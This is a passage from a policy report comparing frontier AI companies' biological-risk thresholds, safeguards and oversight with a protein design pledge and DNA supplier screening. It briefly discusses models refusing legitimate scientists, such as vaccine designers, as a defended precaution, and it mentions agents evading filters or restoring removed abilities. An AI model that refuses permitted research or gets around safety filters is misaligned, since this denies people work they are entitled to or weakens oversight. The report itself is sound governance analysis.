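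Staff then test the model. Automated tests are easy to repeat but measure only how well a model answers questions or completes exercises, so specialists may also try to get dangerous help from it. Some studies also compare how people perform with and without the model. Anthropic runs its capability tests without the filters it uses in its products, so the results indicate what the model could do if those filters failed.

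Managers use the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders can accept or reject it, with oversight from a board committee. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

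If a company decides that its model has reached a threshold in its safety framework, it applies the matching safeguards. For a chatbot, these typically include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past its filters.

Finally, the company publishes its reasoning, usually in a system card that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. One Anthropic report is more than 100 pages long, with one appendix redacted from the public version.

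### Three companies' biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold is for novel weapons. A model reaches it when it can replace a world-leading specialist whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19.

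OpenAI's two levels are similar. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. It is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

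Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind assesses whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, judged against reference scenarios. It also sets alert thresholds at lower levels to give staff time to respond before a model becomes dangerous.

None of these definitions mentions protein design. They are based on what a person could achieve with the model's help, whereas the pledge calls for each developer to look for "meaningful" risks in the software. The companies' approach suits a chatbot better than a protein model.

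The companies' definitions also use fixed baselines, which the pledge lacks. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has only the tools of 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses the baseline of a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. Under the protein designers' marginal-risk approach, each new tool can look harmless compared with the last one. A fixed date makes it harder for a company to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to one released six months earlier.

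The thresholds are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after the 2025 revision, points out that the High level could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those are very different dangers, and two honest managers could disagree about whether a model had reached that level. Anthropic admits it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

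### ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Britain's AI Security Institute tested those safeguards and reported weaknesses to OpenAI, which worked to fix them.

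Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), the model was broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had conservatively treated as reaching the threshold for known weapons, so Anthropic gave it the corresponding safeguards, including real-time filters. Anthropic had written of another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed this threshold.

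Both companies were sensible to act before they had proof. If the model is less dangerous than they feared, some legitimate users get unnecessary refusals, but that is a smaller harm than the real help with a weapon that somebody might have got if the companies had waited and been wrong. An academic group that wants to publish its model's weights has no precaution with so small a downside, because its main choice is whether to publish them at all.

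Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Expert testers found that the model struggled to generate new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a scarce specialist. In July, it had also treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching only the lower threshold.

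The weaknesses are plausible reasons for the decision, but outsiders can't easily tell how close the model came, because Anthropic's summary of the biology results has no clear pass mark. Anthropic is much clearer about AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test of real engineering problems, and the company would expect a model able to replace its research staff to score 85%.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than the lower threshold required, restricting some research abilities that could be used for good or harm. The less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower restrictions. The company's best general model may therefore be the most likely to refuse a scientist designing a vaccine antigen.

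### Who checks these decisions

According to Anthropic's summary, METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, tested Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research. The summary names no outside organisation that checked the biology result. The expert testers may have included people from outside the company, but Anthropic made the decision.

MCNAIR independently reviewed the corresponding decision about Mythos 5.1 using public evidence and highlighted Anthropic's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for novel weapons that it knew of had appeared in May 2026, about three months before the model's release. Expert testing can find problems that automated tests miss, but it is slow and outsiders can rarely repeat it.

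Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reaching either biological threshold does not make a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review at any time.

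About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not consider whether the decisions were right, so a company could pass it despite having underestimated a model.

Employees may be the more effective check. At least 200 receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The protein design pledge has no equivalent provisions.

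### The joint promises behind the frameworks

Many companies write their own safety frameworks because of a joint promise. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection.

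The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is stronger than anything in the protein design pledge, whose drafters only suggest limiting a release. But each company defines its own thresholds and judges its own protections, and the Seoul text includes no penalty for breaking the promise. The deadline was probably its most useful feature, because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by then.

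The most recent joint promise is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it was voluntary.

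The external auditor could be a real improvement, since company frameworks are weakest on external auditing, but much depends on what the auditor may examine. Checking that a company has a committee and follows its procedures would add little to the annual review that Anthropic already commissions. An auditor who could question the company's decision about a biological threshold would add more, but would need specialists in biology and access to confidential test results.

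### How well companies have kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the earlier White House commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

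A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the weight-protection scores probably understate what they do. Even so, the public has little reason to be confident that a company is keeping a promise when outsiders cannot see it doing so.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the quality of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score means that a company's promise falls well short of what those industries expect, not that the company broke it.

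Companies occasionally report their own failures. Anthropic (2026) keeps a history of its policy online, including an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. That year, one set of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one area, staff did not design the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk.

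It was good that Anthropic published this list of lapses, and no protein design laboratory seems to have issued anything like it. But the company dealt with two of them partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and stopped requiring a specific safety margin because the science couldn't support one. Both changes may have been reasonable, but they also meant that the company could relax requirements it had missed.

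On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for models at its lower biological threshold, so that it no longer had to protect their weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that a biological attack by one of many users was more likely to involve evading the filters than stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but it is harder for an outsider to accept because the company was about to need the change.

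### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it removed a general promise from its safety policy. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels," and to stop if those measures weren't ready.

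Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the revision, notes that the company still promises certain protections whatever its competitors do. At both biological thresholds, Anthropic will apply safeguards at least as strong as those it uses now. This policy would not allow a company to release an unprotected model that could help novices make weapons.

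At the higher threshold, however, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It thinks developers of models at this threshold would probably need security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. It firmly commits only to extending its existing level of protection to more kinds of biological work and sharing what it learns about the threats with policymakers.

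Anthropic also retained a promise to delay development if it has a significant lead over its rivals, or if all its leading rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. But the promise applies only to models that have reached the threshold for automating AI research, so a model's ability to help design a novel weapon would not by itself trigger a delay. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly in the policy that it can pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

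The argument from competition has some force. A pause by one company would not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation if another company released it a month later, and a promise that a company expects to break has little value. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a promise to stop is most useful when the company has a lot to lose by stopping. The revision also seems somewhat at odds with the Seoul commitments, under which a company should not proceed if it can't keep severe risks below its own thresholds, whatever its rivals do.

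If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

Careful DNA suppliers, who face the same problem, have kept screening while asking Congress for a law. Anthropic also wants outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers, but it weakened its own promise before that oversight existed.

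In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still says it will not deploy a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI too makes some allowance for competition, because it can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

OpenAI has already applied the Critical level in cybersecurity, though not in biology. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards for release. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released. Two weeks before that announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework, so its biological thresholds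 may also change.

### Four kinds of promise side by side

The table compares the main features of the four kinds of promise. The column on company frameworks describes what those frameworks share, since their details differ.

| | Protein design pledge | Bio Funders Compact | DNA suppliers' protocol | Company safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Individual scientists who sign | Funders that sign | Member companies | The company that wrote it |
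| Trigger | The scientist's own judgement that a risk is meaningful | A research proposal that raises biological risks | Every order, with further checks after a match | A model that reaches a capability threshold |
| Required action | Evaluate software, try to reduce risks, and buy DNA from suppliers that screen | Review proposals and monitor funded research | Check the sequence and the customer, then supply or refuse | Apply stronger safeguards, and in some cases delay |
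| Outside check | None | None for the funder | A test when a supplier joins | Limited, and mostly by arrangement with the company |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of colleagues' respect | None for the funder, but a researcher can lose a grant | Unclear | Criticism, with legal penalties in a few places |
| Who can amend it | The signatories, by no stated procedure | NTI, in consultation with signatories | The consortium | The company |

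California's SB 53 now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still have a lot of freedom over what it contains. The state can seek penalties from developers that don't comply. Anthropic covers these legal duties in documents separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, among others, and takes account of guidance from bodies such as the European Commission.

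A company framework has some clear advantages over the pledge. It specifies a trigger in advance, assigns particular people to decide whether a model has reached it, and remains in force when an employee leaves. Companies can also afford safeguards that no university laboratory could run. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

The pledge reaches much further than a company's framework, with signatories in many laboratories that no AI company controls. No single signatory can weaken it for everyone else, whereas a company can change its own policy alone. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it published and explained each change, but outsiders had no vote. The protein designers also have less commercial reason than AI companies to downplay a risk, though career concerns could still give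 academics a reason to do so.

The suppliers' protocol is in some ways the most practical of the four, because it requires a specific action on every order and nobody has to agree first on how dangerous AI has become.

### Two developers with the same ability

Suppose a university team and an AI company each finish a model in the same month, and the two models are equally good at designing small proteins that attach to a chosen target.

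The professor who leads the university team has signed the protein design pledge, so she has promised to evaluate the software before release. Two members of her team spend three weeks looking for dangerous uses. They have no accepted test to follow and find nothing they consider a meaningful risk. The pledge treats openness as the starting point, so the team publishes the weights with a paragraph about dual use. The team has made a few of the proteins using DNA from a supplier that screens its orders, and has kept every promise that applied.

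If CEPI had funded the project, the team would have had to justify that decision first. But the team used general university funds, so no funder reviews the release.

The company built its protein design ability into a general-purpose model. The threshold in its framework depends on whether the whole model, which can also explain laboratory methods and correct mistakes, would significantly help a novice make a known weapon, not on whether the proteins are dangerous. The specialists can't rule out that it would, so the managers treat the model as having reached the threshold.

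The company releases its model as an online service with filters and publishes the test results. Biologists at recognised institutions can apply for fewer restrictions. Some wait several weeks, and a scientist at a small institute unknown to the company gives up and downloads the university's model instead.

The same protein design ability has now reached the public with very different protections. The company's model has its protections mainly because of the other things it can do. A separate protein design tool from the company might not have reached the threshold, because a tool that only produces sequences gives a novice much less help. The company could still have restricted that tool, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProteo, but the company's framework might not have required it.

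Six months later, an outside researcher discovers that both models are better at designing something harmful than their developers realised. The company changes its filters that afternoon. The professor posts a warning and removes the files from her website, but hundreds of people already have copies.

Her decision has also had benefits that the company's did not. Scientists in several countries have improved the model, and the researcher who found the problem could examine the model without asking permission. If only the company's version had existed, he might never have got enough access to find the problem. If the company had later withdrawn its service or doubled the price, laboratories that depended on it would have had to start again.

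### Agents that use the tools

The example becomes harder if somebody uses the company's agent to operate the university's tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a combination may have abilities that do not appear when evaluators test either part alone. Both developers could therefore test carefully and still miss the danger.

The Forum distinguishes two ways the combination could increase risk. Agents could make existing biological abilities available to more people, or they could help experts do things that were previously impractical, by coordinating several tools and repeatedly improving a design. Company thresholds about novices target the first risk, while thresholds about novel weapons are closer to the second.

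Managed access to biological tools, as suggested in the pledge, may also become less effective. The Forum thinks that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools from published research and open-source software. They may also help users restore abilities that developers removed.

Neither the pledge nor the company frameworks fully cover AI agents that use biological tools. The pledge asks scientists to evaluate their own software, but most of them cannot see AI companies' confidential test results. The company frameworks cover general-purpose models, but a company cannot test its agent with every biological tool. Part of OpenAI's Critical level covers models connected to tools and equipment, but that part applies only if the system could complete the whole process without a human, and an agent could be dangerous well before then.

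The distinction between general-purpose models and specialised protein design tools is also fading. Anthropic now tests its general-purpose models on protein design. In one test, a model must design new proteins that meet a set of requirements, and computer methods estimate whether they would fold into a stable structure. Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0%, compared with 20.2% for the smaller Sonnet 5. These scores compare Anthropic's own models and don't show that any of them can replace a specialised tool. But they mean that some of the capabilities protein designers pledged to evaluate are now appearing in software made by people who never signed the pledge.

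The Forum suggests that AI companies evaluate agents together with biological tools and monitor how agents use them. Warning signs may be spread across several actions, such as running code and retrieving data, so a filter that reads only one question and its answer could miss them. For riskier work, companies could require extra authorisation, keep logs or have a person review what the agent does. They could also let trusted users working on defensive projects try new connections between agents and tools before opening them to everyone.

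Companies that run their agents as a service could adopt these suggestions without waiting for the protein designers. But the Forum accepts that AI developers cannot monitor biological tools in general. It wants them to work with the makers of those tools, governments and researchers on common tests and standards, though its brief includes no assigned tasks or deadlines.

A company can monitor an agent only while it controls the service. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, biological misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models offered this way, because small cases would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. However, even the first successful misuse in biology could be very serious. The argument also does not apply to an open-weight agent run on a private computer with an open-weight protein model, because no company can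 see the requests or withdraw the software. The first person with a chance to ask questions may then be an employee of a DNA supplier.
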